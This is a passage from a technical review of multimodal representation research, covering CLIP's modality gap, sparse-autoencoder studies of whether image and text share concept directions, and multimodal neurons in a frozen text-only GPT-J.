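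The researchers traced much of the problem to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current one in a transformer. Attention gives every token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. If a text token with a score of 3 competes with an image token with a score of 1, the text gets 88% of the attention. But if every token is an image token with a score of 1, they all get equal shares, just as they would with scores of 3. Training on images alone therefore creates no pressure to correct the difference. When the researchers manually raised the scores of the neglected evidence, models detected more contradictions, with gains of up to 43 percentage points across languages and 18 across modalities.

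They then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-VL, a model that accepts images and text, on the same instructions in two arrangements. In the first, each example contained either a text instruction or an instruction about an image. In the second, each example contained one of each, and the model had to answer both. The first arrangement barely changed the imbalance in attention, while the second reduced it by 34% and doubled the rate at which the model detected contradictions between text and images. In a similar experiment with Llama-3, combining English and Chinese instructions in each example reduced the imbalance by a factor of four.

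This resembles the result for ε = 0. In both cases, a network can handle each form of input well while the relation between the two remains poorly adjusted, because no training example depends on that relation. But the relation Wu and colleagues measured was how a model divides its attention, and they didn't test whether a probe trained on text worked on images. The instructions they combined also didn't have to be about the same thing. An example that asks for a poem about autumn and a count of the cars in a photograph can teach a model to attend to both inputs, but it gives no information about which image features correspond to which words.

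## Why do image and text embeddings stay apart in contrastive models?

In CLIP, the embeddings of a photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" are far apart, even though contrastive training rewards similar embeddings for a picture and its caption.

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran 5,000 captioned photographs through CLIP and found that the image embeddings occupied one region and the text embeddings another. CLIP rescales every embedding to length one, so two embeddings can be at most 2 apart. The average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.82 apart. The group named this separation the modality gap and also found it in contrastive models for videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

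They then moved the image and text embeddings towards each other. They subtracted λΔ from each image embedding and added it to each text embedding, where Δ is the average image embedding minus the average text embedding, and rescaled every result to length one. For each value of λ, they recalculated CLIP's training loss. At CLIP's own settings, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as they closed the gap.

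### Why a gap costs so little

For a batch of N pairs, with image embeddings xᵢ and text embeddings yᵢ, the image-to-text half of the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ)].

Here xᵢ · yⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i and text j. The fraction is the share that image i's own caption gets among all captions in the batch, and the loss is low when it is close to one. The other half of the loss compares each text with all the images in the same way, and the full loss is the average of the two halves. The temperature τ determines how much small differences in similarity matter. CLIP learns τ during training, starting at 0.07 and ending at 0.01.

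Only the differences between an image's similarities affect its share. Suppose that every image has the component a along one extra direction, every text has the component b along it, and the other directions hold the content. If uᵢ and vⱼ are the content parts, each rescaled to length one, then

xᵢ · yⱼ = √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²) (uᵢ · vⱼ) + ab.

The product ab is the same for every image-text pair, so exp(ab/τ) multiplies the top of the fraction and every term at the bottom, and cancels. The offset affects the loss only through the factor in front of uᵢ · vⱼ. That factor is below one because each embedding has length one, and a larger offset leaves less of that length for content.

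With a = 0.6 and b = −0.6, that factor is 0.64 and ab is −0.36:

| What an image is compared with | Similarity without a gap | Similarity with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Its own caption, perfectly matched | 1 | 0.28 |
| An unrelated caption | 0 | −0.36 |
| An unrelated image | 0 | 0.36 |

The difference between the right caption and the unrelated one has shrunk from 1 to 0.64. Lowering the temperature from 0.01 to 0.0064 exactly offsets this, since 0.64/0.0064 and 1/0.01 are both 100. The loss is then the same as without a gap, although the average image and the average text are at least 1.2 apart. The loss doesn't include the last row of the table, because CLIP's training doesn't compare images with images.

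CLIP's training keeps the temperature from falling below 0.01, so this compensation has a limit. With the temperature fixed at 0.01, a gap adds almost nothing to the loss on pairs that the model gets right, and it lowers the loss on pairs that it gets wrong. With a single wrong caption, the loss for an image is log(1 + exp(−m/τ)), where τ is the temperature and m is the image's similarity to the right caption minus its similarity to the wrong one. A margin m of 0.3 gives a loss of about 10⁻¹³. The gap in the example shrinks the margin to 0.192 and raises the loss to about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is still practically zero. If the wrong caption is more similar by 0.1, the gap lowers the loss from 10 to 6.4.

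Real gaps are close to this one-direction picture, a version of the marker arrangement from the four-neuron example. A dictionary entry active on every image and no text would contribute such an offset. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* found that a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and the average text. Images and texts also differed beyond this offset. In 21 of the 23 combinations, their distributions were still distinguishable after the researchers subtracted each group's average.

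### Where the gap comes from

The arithmetic explains why a gap can persist through training, but not how it forms. Liang and colleagues traced the gap's origin to untrained networks, which map all inputs to nearly the same direction, so the embeddings form a narrow cone. In a randomly initialized ResNet, a common type of image network, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Networks given random noise as input also produced a narrow cone, and each new set of random weights produced a different one. CLIP's image and text encoders have different initial weights, so their embeddings start out in separate cones.

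The group trained two CLIP models from scratch to test whether the gap depends on the embeddings starting in separate cones. In the ordinary model, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which reduced the initial gap to 0.04. By the end of training, it had grown to 0.75. Starting with separate cones made the final gap larger, but training created a gap even without them.

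Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, removed the difference between the modalities by giving two copies of a small encoder the same starting weights and training them on pairs of altered versions of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the outputs of the two copies separated almost at once and ended 0.75 apart, and a linear probe always identified which copy had produced an embedding. At temperatures of about 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07 and the probe was little more accurate than chance. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) had already reported a gap in an idealized setting designed to rule out the earlier explanations, and proposed calling it a "contrastive gap".

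Low temperatures help keep the gap open because of the pairs that a model gets wrong. When Liang and colleagues repeated their shifting experiment at higher temperatures, closing the gap began to lower the loss. Fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 also closed or greatly reduced the gap. They then reproduced the low-temperature repulsion between the modalities in a simulation with six pairs of points on a sphere, two of them mismatched. The repulsion disappeared when they removed the mismatch.

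Mager and colleagues explain this by considering very low temperatures, where the loss for an image is roughly the difference between its highest similarity to any caption and its similarity to its own caption, divided by τ. If the model can't avoid some errors, it can still reduce the loss they cause by making all the similarities more alike. This is the drop from 10 to 6.4 in the calculation above. The argument applies only if there are errors that further training can't remove, and it doesn't predict how large the gap will be.

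In *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed how the gap changes during training. They assumed that image and text embeddings have opposite offsets along one direction, as in the example, and proved that the gap tends to grow at the start of training, when most pairs are mismatched. The gap grew within the first ten steps for all 100 random initializations of CLIP that they tried.

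Once the pairs match, the gap shrinks, but with a learned temperature it shrinks no faster than 1/(log t)², where t is training time. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million reduces it only fourfold. Because lowering the temperature and closing the gap both make differences in similarity count for more, the falling temperature makes the loss so small that little pressure remains to close the gap. The gap in a CLIP model trained on 2,048 pairs followed the predicted curve.

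The theory fits the slow decline better than the gap in the finished CLIP model. In Yaras and colleagues' equation, the offset shrinks roughly in proportion to the square of the temperature. Lowering the temperature from CLIP's initial 0.07 to its final 0.01 should therefore reduce an offset of 0.6 to about 0.01, but Liang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.82. One likely reason is that the equation treats the offset as a single number that training can adjust as directly as the temperature, whereas in a real encoder the offset depends on many weights.

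### Captions, collapse and flattening

Captions may be one source of the errors. "A dog on grass" describes thousands of photographs, so even a perfect encoder couldn't match it to the right one. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) argues that this imbalance of information between captions and images limits how well the embeddings can align and triggers the gap. It calls the gap a symptom of changes that spread the shares more evenly among the candidates.

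The offset in the example has that effect. At a temperature of 0.01, two captions that differ in similarity by 0.01 get shares of 73% and 27% without a gap, but 65% and 35% with one. But the imbalance can't be necessary for a gap, because the two encoders in the digit experiment received equally informative images.

*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reaches a different conclusion by studying the lowest possible loss instead of how training proceeds. With infinitely many pairs and encoders that can produce any arrangement of embeddings, the loss is lowest when each image's embedding coincides with its text's and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere, which leaves no gap. The paper proves that if the modalities are confined to cones of a fixed width, the loss of the central pair is lowest when the cones' centres coincide.

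A gap remains only in the third case, where images and texts lie in two different hyperplanes (flat subspaces with one dimension fewer than the whole space). The gap then equals the smallest angle the hyperplanes can form. The paper concludes that the real cause is collapse, meaning each modality uses only some of the available dimensions. CLIP's embeddings do collapse in this way. But the proof assumes that the hyperplanes can't rotate to coincide, and the reason they can't is a large part of what needs to be explained.

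A gap can remain after training even if the embeddings weren't collapsed at the start. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) started simulations with points spread equally in every direction, and training still left a gap. They also showed mathematically how training can preserve an initial gap.

The proof starts with two tight clusters that are far apart, as in an untrained CLIP model. If a text is closer to the images than the other texts are, the shares it gets from all the images in the batch add up to more than one, and gradient descent pushes it back. If it is further away, they add up to less than one, and it moves closer. The texts therefore settle at the same distance from the images, and the images likewise settle at the same distance from the texts, so both clusters lose their spread in the direction of the gap.

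Suppose every text and every image then has a total share of exactly one. Attraction and repulsion along the gap cancel, so the offset stops changing while training continues to align the other directions. This assumption holds when each image matches exactly one text, and it held approximately late in the group's simulations, but not early on. The theorem doesn't explain how a gap appears when training starts without one, as in the digit experiment.

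Most of these accounts describe different stages of training and can be true together. The best possible solution has no gap, but ordinary training starts with one and quickly flattens each modality's embeddings along the direction of the gap, which leaves little pressure to close it. Mismatched pairs at a low temperature can also widen the gap or create it. The flattening is a small collapse, so the collapse researchers observe in trained models may partly result from the process that preserves the gap.

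The evidence shows that the gap between image and text embeddings doesn't require separate cones, unequal information or an initial collapse. It doesn't show how much each of these contributes to the gap of 0.82 in CLIP. The proofs treat embeddings as points or offsets that can move freely, and the cleanest experiment used a small encoder and handwritten digits.

### Does closing the gap help?

The clearest benefit is in searching collections of both images and texts. In the table above, an image has a similarity of 0.36 with an unrelated image but only 0.28 with its own caption, so every other image in the collection ranks ahead of the right text. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* measured search quality with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant items appear nearer the top of the first ten results. CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google, scored 0.0002 on average.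 Removing the gap direction raised the score to 0.216, and subtracting each modality's average embedding raised it to 0.242. Removing a random direction had no effect.

In ordinary retrieval and classification, all the candidates belong to one modality. Removing the component along the gap between image and text embeddings would rarely matter if it were exactly the same for every text. Real texts differ slightly in this component, so simple shifts along the gap change their ranking.

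CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with texts that contain the class names. Suppose that the average image has a component of 0.6 along the gap, while the text for "dog" has −0.60 and the text for "frog" has −0.58. Subtracting 0.6 from every image's component along the gap raises its similarity to "dog" by 0.36 and to "frog" by 0.348. At a temperature of 0.01, this difference of 0.012 multiplies the odds of "dog" over "frog" by more than three.

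In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, this kind of shift changed 27% of the models' predictions. It turned 7.8% of all predictions from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, so average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. Subtracting each modality's whole average embedding instead improved classification by about 2.5 points.

Rescaling causes a separate problem in retrieval. If we delete the gap direction, a text with a component of −0.6 along it keeps 80% of its length, while one with −0.5 keeps 87%. Restoring both to length one multiplies their similarities to any query by 1.25 and 1.15, which favours the first text. Mean recall, the average success rate at finding the right item in the top one, five or ten results, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Correcting for these lengths raised it to 0.84.

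The remaining distance between the averages is therefore a poor measure of whether a shift has worked. *Decipher the Modality Gap* tested three methods on the CIFAR-10 photographs. CLIP began with an angle of 75 degrees between the modalities and 89% accuracy.

| Change to the embeddings | Angle between modalities | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75° | 89% |
| Shift by the average difference | 7° | 81% |
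| Remove the few dimensions that drive the gap | 73° | 15% |
| Keep only an estimated shared subspace | 5° | 86% |

Even the best of the three lowered accuracy slightly. When Liang and colleagues tried different shifts on five classification tasks, the best shift raised accuracy by at most about 2.4 percentage points, and accuracy on some tasks was higher with a larger gap.

Chowers and colleagues avoid these problems by shifting only along the part of the gap perpendicular to all the differences between text embeddings. This changes an image's squared distance to every text by the same amount, so the ranking of texts stays the same. The shift makes the model less sensitive to noise in the embeddings, but it can't improve accuracy on clean data because it preserves the ranking.

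Retraining the encoders can change more than the offset. Yaras and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch, keeping the temperature higher than usual or swapping some image and text embeddings during training. Models with smaller gaps were better at retrieving images from captions and captions from images. Classification accuracy depended more on how evenly the embeddings spread over the sphere, and had no clear relationship with the gap.

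A high temperature can also badly hurt a model's performance. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned the original CLIP on captioned photographs and gradually raised the temperature to 0.7. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this shrank the gap from 0.88 to 0.02 and made the objects in a picture much easier to identify with a linear probe. But the model ranked the right caption first for only 50% of images instead of 76%, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 52% to 16%. Yaras and colleagues may have gotten better results partly because the highest fixed temperature they report was 0.1.

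A low temperature still matters for telling similar items apart, so Mager and colleagues also tried to close the gap while keeping the temperature low. They swapped the image and text embeddings of a few pairs in each batch, so that the loss also compared some images with other images and some texts with other texts. With these comparisons, the gap no longer cancels out of the loss. In the table's example, the right caption is now compared with an unrelated image that scores higher (0.36 to 0.28), so the gap increases the loss.

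Exchanging 1% of the pairs reduced the gap to 0.12 and left retrieval almost unchanged. ImageNet accuracy was 54%, two points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Exchanging half the pairs reduced the gap to 0.05 but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 46%. The models with exchanged pairs also started from a slightly higher temperature, so the exchange may not explain the whole difference. Even 54% is well below the 63% that *Decipher the Modality Gap* reports for a smaller CLIP model without fine-tuning, so the method may have helped partly by preserving more of what CLIP had learned before fine-tuning.

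The same experiments included a method from *It's Not a Modality Gap* that adds loss terms to encourage close pairs and evenly spread embeddings. It also produced a gap of 0.12, but its ImageNet accuracy was 44%. Two models with the same gap therefore differed by ten percentage points in accuracy, which supports the conclusion of *Two Effects, One Trigger* that other factors usually affect performance more than the gap does.

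Changing the embedding space can almost eliminate the distance. In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) left FLAVA, an existing image and text model, unchanged and trained a small network on top of it to process both image and text embeddings. A final step turned each output into positive numbers that add up to one. On a standard set of captioned photographs, the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding fell from 0.81 to 0.012.

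These embeddings tend to be close together anyway, so the researchers also divided the distance by the typical spread within each modality. This relative gap fell less, from 1.00 to 0.24. The score for finding images from captions rose from 0.630 to 0.686, but the same network without the final step scored 0.688 with a relative gap of 0.44. The improvement therefore came from the extra training, not from closing the gap.

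## Does a contrastive model hold one concept or two matched copies?

The average image embedding and the average text embedding differ mostly along one direction, but the embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. In the rest of the space, CLIP could store "dog" along a single direction for both photographs and captions, or along two directions that overlap enough for a photograph of a dog to match its caption. Three research groups have investigated this by training sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of CLIP and similar models. Their conclusions conflict, partly because the design of a sparse autoencoder affects how many shared concepts it finds.

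### How to score a dictionary entry

These autoencoders usually train on a mixture of image and text embeddings. In most of them, the encoder scores every entry and keeps the few highest scores as activations zᵢ, whereas the earlier ones for Claude used a penalty on activity. The reconstruction is again x̂ = Σ zᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of entry i, and the loss has no term for modality or meaning.

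After training, each entry gets a modality score,

μᵢ = Eᵢ(images) / (Eᵢ(images) + Eᵢ(texts)),

which is 1 if the entry is active only on images and 0 if it is active only on text. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, define E as the entry's average activation. Dhimoïla and colleagues use the average squared activation, which they call energy. The choice matters for lopsided entries. One that is active equally often on both modalities, but three times as strongly on images, scores 0.75 by the first definition and 0.9 by the second.

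Dhimoïla and colleagues count an entry as bimodal if its score is between 0.05 and 0.95, though an entry at the upper limit has 19 times as much energy on images as on text. Moving the limits changed little, because most scores in their dictionaries were close to 0, 0.5 or 1. The score doesn't measure meaning, so an entry like the earlier one for pugs and the word "umpire" could count as bimodal.

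### Single-modality entries that work in pairs

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained dictionaries on 600,000 embeddings of photographs and captions. The embeddings came from three contrastive models (CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2) and one autoregressive model (AIMv2). In all four, most dictionary entries were active almost exclusively on either images or text. These single-modality entries also accounted for nearly all the total activity.

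This result was stable across training runs. The researchers trained five dictionaries of 4,096 entries on the same SigLIP2 embeddings and matched their entries as closely as possible. The average similarity between matched directions was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 entries that accounted for about 99% of the activity. The most active entries also stayed much the same when the training mixture varied from five images per text to five texts per image. This stability doesn't prove that the entries are correct, because a method can produce the same error every time.

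If the entries are separate, something still has to make a photograph similar to its caption. Suppose the image has activations zᵢ and the caption has activations z′ⱼ. The similarity of their reconstructions is

x̂ · ŷ = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ).

Two different entries contribute to this sum if they are active on the same pair and their directions overlap. Papadimitriou and colleagues average each term over matching pairs and call the result the bridge score of entries i and j. The bridge scores add up to the average similarity between a reconstructed image and its reconstructed caption. High scores often linked one entry to a cluster of others. For example, they linked an image entry for surfboards to several text entries for related descriptions.

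Many entries were active on only one modality, but their directions were poor at telling images from text when the researchers used them as classifiers. The researchers attribute this to the encoder's cutoff. Suppose that images have a component of 0.6 along the gap and texts have −0.6, as in the earlier example, and that the direction for "dog" has a cosine of just 0.05 with the gap. If a photograph and its caption both contain 0.25 of "dog", the photograph scores 0.28 and the caption scores 0.22. With a cutoff of 0.25, the entry is active on the photograph but not on the caption.

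### What a small reward for sharing changes

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from the assumption that a concept shared by both modalities should have the same energy in each. To favor dictionaries of this kind, they subtract a reward from the usual loss:

loss = reconstruction error − β · (average cosine similarity between the activations for an image and for its caption).

The reward is stricter than the assumption. An entry that is active on half of the images and half of the captions, but never on both an image and its matching caption, has equal energy in both modalities but gets no reward.

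The reward also works only in a narrow range of β. Below about 0.0001, it had almost no effect on CLIP's dictionary. Above 0.001, some entries became active on every input, which increases the reward by making all activations more alike, even though these entries don't represent a concept. The researchers chose the largest β that reduced the explained variance by less than 0.05.

They also used a different encoder, described in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025). The encoder picks the entry that best fits the embedding, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. This could avoid the cutoff problem, because in the example above the photograph and the caption both score 0.25 for "dog" once the encoder has subtracted the offsets.

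Dhimoïla and colleagues applied the method to six contrastive models, using a million image-caption pairs. They measured how much of the total bridge score involved at least one bimodal entry, rather than two unimodal entries. In the smaller of two CLIP models, this share was 25% without the reward and 81% with it. The reward made reconstruction only slightly worse.

The paper concludes that bimodal entries carry the entire alignment between images and text, but this overstates the result. With the reward, bimodal entries were involved in 60% to 94% of the alignment across the six models, and that share includes links between a bimodal entry and a unimodal one. Even without the reward, the share was more than half in four of the models.

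The strongest unimodal entries looked like versions of the gap. The high-energy text-only entries were in effect small variations on a single text offset. They had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with each other, and no two were ever active at once. Together they covered 46% of all inputs, and since half of the inputs were texts, nearly every text activated one of them.

The researchers deleted all the unimodal entries to find out what they contribute, then rebuilt the embeddings from the rest. In the smaller CLIP model, the distance between the average image and the average text fell from 0.72 to 0.04. The table shows how often each model then ranked the right match first among 256 candidates.

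| Model | All entries | All entries, averages subtracted | Bimodal entries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 88.2% | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| CLIP, larger | 90.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 95.2% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 96.4% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| SigLIP | 90.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 30.7% | 33.0% | 31.3% |

Subtracting the averages removes only the offset, so the difference between the last two columns roughly measures how much the other unimodal entries help with matching. The difference is almost 14 percentage points in the smaller CLIP model, so some of its unimodal entries help connect images with text, as Papadimitriou and colleagues found. It is close to zero in the larger OpenCLIP model, although it rose to about three points on a set of photographs that the dictionaries weren't trained on.

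These figures describe reconstructions, and a reconstruction from 20 entries leaves out a lot. Replacing the smaller CLIP model's embeddings with reconstructions lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 60% to 35% before the researchers deleted anything. The missing part could contain shared concepts, separate ones or both.

### Do the two directions coincide?

Each dictionary entry has one direction, so a dictionary trained on both modalities can't show whether a concept's image and text directions differ slightly. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained one dictionary on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. It then looked for an image entry and a text entry that tended to be active on matching image-text pairs, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between their directions.

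In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, entries that were active together more often had more similar directions. But the distances between directions did not cluster near zero, even for entries whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.8. The image and text entries for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42.

The researchers repeated the measurement with human labels, so that it didn't depend on which entries were active together. They used 65 object categories from COCO, each marked in at least 50 photographs and named in at least 50 captions. For each category, they chose the image entry that best separated photographs with the object from photographs without it, and used the captions to choose a text entry in the same way. The mean distance between the two directions was 0.511, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.489, or an angle of about 61 degrees. Unrelated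 directions in a space with this many dimensions would usually be about 90 degrees apart.

Some of this distance comes from imprecise dictionaries. When Lee and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same modality with different random seeds, matching entries were about 0.17 apart, compared with 0.56 between modalities. For entries in the most stable 5% of both dictionaries, the distance between modalities fell to 0.27. Random variation between runs should be small for these entries, so it probably can't explain the remaining distance.

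A second explanation, harder to exclude, is that the two entries may represent slightly different concepts. The best image entry for a surfboard might also respond to waves, while the best text entry responds only to the word. An angle between them would then reflect differences in content as well as in how the model encodes it. The best automatic matching in the study reproduced the pairs chosen from human labels for only 29 of the 65 categories.

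Separate dictionaries were nevertheless more useful for finding captions. Lee and colleagues compared images and captions by their activations, using the smaller CLIP model. With one dictionary trained on both modalities, the right caption ranked first for 6.1% of images. Adding the reward from Dhimoïla and colleagues gave 4.7%, a difference within the variation between runs. Separate dictionaries with matched entries reached 16.0%. This doesn't refute the equal-energy results, because Lee and colleagues used the reward with a standard encoder and tested activations instead of rebuilt embeddings.

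One-to-one matching also missed some of the correspondence. In a single run, it ranked the right caption first for 18.7% of images, while a method that could rotate the whole set of activations, and so match one entry to a combination of others, did so for 25.5%. This agrees with the clusters of links that Papadimitriou and colleagues found.

### How the tool can produce its own answer

Lee and colleagues also worked out when a dictionary trained on both modalities will split or merge a concept. Suppose "dog" is represented by the unit vector φ in images and ψ in text, with cosine similarity ρ. Two entries can reconstruct both vectors perfectly, while the best single entry lies halfway between them and loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of each one's squared length. So if there are enough entries and most concepts are inactive on any given input, reconstruction alone favors splitting the concept,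 however small the angle between φ and ψ.

This is one cause of the modality split, in which a concept activates different entries in images and text. The cutoff described above is another, because it can make an entry activate for only one modality even when the image and text directions are the same.

A reward for similar activations changes the calculation. In a simplified version with weight λ, the single entry earns λ(1 + ρ)/2, while two separate entries earn nothing. Merging costs 1 − ρ over the two modalities, so it gives the lower loss when

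λ > 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

At a cosine of 0.99, merging loses 0.5% of the squared length and is worthwhile once λ exceeds about 0.01. At a cosine of 0.5, it loses 25% and is worthwhile only if λ exceeds 0.67. The same embeddings can therefore produce one entry or two, depending on the λ the researcher chooses.

A dictionary with too few entries also has to merge features, and it merges those that are close in angle, even if their meanings differ. If "dog" in images is closer to "wolf" in images than to "dog" in text, a small dictionary may merge the image features for dogs and wolves but keep the two versions of "dog" separate.

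Dhimoïla and colleagues trained several kinds of dictionary on the smaller CLIP model, so we can see how much the choice of dictionary matters. The table gives the share of the total bridge score that involves a bimodal entry, calculated from the ratios they report. The small dictionaries have eight entries per embedding dimension, with about 20 entries active at a time. The large ones have 64 per dimension, with about 50 active.

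| Encoder | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 32% | 63% |
| JumpReLU (ReLU with a learned cutoff) | 49% | 59% |
| Fixed number of entries per input | 66% | 64% |
| Fixed average number per batch | 49% | 73% |
| One entry at a time | 25% | 53% |
| One entry at a time, with the reward | 81% | 73% |

All these figures describe the same model. The reward makes a large difference among the small dictionaries, but among the large ones a standard encoder does just as well without it. Costa and colleagues report that the one-at-a-time encoder reveals structure common to both modalities that standard dictionaries miss, but without the reward that encoder has the lowest share in both columns.

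A training method can guarantee that models share dictionary entries. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) trained a joint dictionary on CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder and DINO, which learned from images without captions. For each photograph and caption, it added up the three models' scores for every entry and made all three use the entries with the highest totals. This left no entries that were active in some models but never in others, compared with 48.8% when each model used its own top scores.

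A shared dictionary makes models easier to compare, but it can't show that DINO and CLIP's text encoder share a direction, because each model has its own direction for every entry. Training separate dictionaries has the opposite bias. It can't produce a bimodal entry, so a concept found in both modalities always appears as two entries, and the informative result is the angle between them.

### Tests with a known answer

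With real embeddings, nobody knows the true concepts. Two of the groups therefore built artificial ones.

Dhimoïla and colleagues gave each artificial image a strong image-only feature and each artificial text a strong text-only feature to imitate the gap. They then added shared concepts. In one test, each concept's image and text directions had a cosine of 0.999. In the other, the cosine was only 0.1 higher than the average similarity of a matching pair. The dictionaries had as many entries as there were true concepts, which researchers can't arrange for a real model.

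The score is the average cosine similarity between each learned entry's activations and those of its true counterpart, so 1 would be perfect recovery.

| Artificial embeddings | Standard loss | With the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text directions nearly identical | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Image and text directions clearly different | 0.83 | 0.81 |

When the concepts were shared, the standard loss produced false unimodal entries. Its reconstructions still explained at least 99% of the variance, so a researcher who checked only the reconstructions would have missed the failure. The reward helped, although the result of 0.52 is far from perfect. When the directions differed, the reward did not create false bimodal entries.

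Lee and colleagues varied the angle more gradually. They used 1,024 shared concepts, plus 512 that occurred only in images and 512 that occurred only in text, each active on about 1% of inputs. A dictionary trained on both modalities often merged directions that were close but not identical, which raised its error. Separate dictionaries with the same total number of entries avoided this. When the two directions were identical, the joint dictionary did better.

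The merging is surprising because the joint dictionary had 8,192 entries for only 3,072 directions, which in theory was more than enough to split every concept. But a trained dictionary doesn't always find the best solution, and some of its entries may never become active, so even a very large one can merge close directions.

The two tests also gave conflicting results for the standard method, which failed in one and worked well in the other when directions coincided. The first used the one-at-a-time encoder and gave every input a strong offset, while the second used a standard encoder and had no such offset. Either difference could be responsible, and varying them separately would show which.

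### A shared part and a remainder

Part of the dispute is about how to describe the same vectors. Any two directions of equal length can be written as

φ = c + r and ψ = c − r,

where c is their average and r is half their difference. These two parts are at right angles. With the mean cosine of 0.489, the common part c has 74% of the squared length and r has the other 26%. We can call this two directions 61 degrees apart, or one shared direction with a correction for each modality. Both descriptions rebuild the embeddings exactly. One is clearly simpler only when the two directions nearly coincide or have little in common.

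The three sets of results fit a model in which each modality has a strong offset and the image and text directions for a concept partly overlap. Even a weak overlap is enough for contrastive training, because a low temperature can make up for it. Lee and colleagues suggest that common concepts may align better, because the average similarity of matching pairs depends more on concepts that are active often. The smaller distance between their most stable entries fits this, but they didn't test frequency directly.

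Overlap probably also differs between models. The larger OpenCLIP model had the highest share of bimodal links without a reward, at 90%. It was also the model where Lee and colleagues found almost no advantage for separate dictionaries, which ranked the right caption first for 27.4% of images, against 26.5% for a joint dictionary. The dispute is based mainly on the smaller CLIP model, so the answer may be different for other models.

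An experiment on r could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers would first subtract each modality's average embedding from its embeddings. Then, for each matched pair of entries, they would remove the component along r from the original image embeddings, not from reconstructions, and measure how well the images still matched their captions. As controls, they would remove equally large components along c and along a random direction.

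If r contains only detail specific to images, as the equal-energy account implies, removing it should leave matching unchanged or improve it. With the average cosine above, the similarity between the image and text versions of a concept would rise from 0.49 to 0.74. If images and captions instead match through links between many separate entries, the r for "surfboard" may overlap with the text directions for "wave" or "beach". Removing it would then make the right captions harder to find.

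## Which parts of a generative model do text and images share?

CLIP's training compares image vectors with text vectors directly, whereas a model that writes about pictures is trained only to predict the right words and, in some cases, the right images. Text and images can therefore share weights or features in some layers and not in others.

### Giving pictures to a text-only model

In late fusion, the language model has usually trained on a lot of text before it receives any images. In 2023, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues studied an extreme case in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. Their language model, GPT-J, had trained only on text, and their image encoder, BEIT, had trained only on images without captions. A single linear layer, trained on captioned images, turned BEIT's output for each of 196 image patches into a vector of the size GPT-J accepts. GPT-J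 stayed frozen while this layer trained, so its neurons' weights came only from text.

The researchers tested whether the linear layer did all the translating, which would mean turning a patch that shows a horse into something close to the input vector for "horse". They found the five word vectors nearest to each projected patch and measured how well those words fitted the image using CLIPScore, a measure of image-text match based on CLIP. The words scored 19.17, no better than words near random vectors (19.22), while nouns people had used to describe the images scored 27.89.

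The translation had to happen inside GPT-J. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds a fixed output vector to the token's representation, scaled by how active the neuron is. To find the neurons that contribute to a caption word such as "horse", the researchers multiplied each neuron's activation on the image patches by the gradient of the model's score for "horse" with respect to that activation. The product roughly estimates how much the score would drop without the neuron. They then identified the words that each neuron's output vector makes more likely. Neuron 2019 in layer 14, for example, was active on horses in photographs and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

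Most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Switching off the top 6,400, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the caption word by 80% on average. Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect. GPT-J therefore produces the word "horse" from photographs of horses through output directions it had learned from text alone. The experiment didn't test whether the same neurons also respond to the typed word "horse", so it doesn't show that they are shared units in the sense used earlier.

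### Where do image tokens begin to resemble text?

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that language models represent inputs with similar meanings close together in a common space, whatever their language or modality. The name comes from a theory of the brain in which a central hub integrates information from regions that each specialize in one sense. Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to an activation from an earlier layer to get a probability for every word in the vocabulary. In intermediate layers, the lens produced words from the model's dominant language even when the input was in another language. The lens gave similar results for LLaVA, which accepts images, and SALMONN, which accepts audio.

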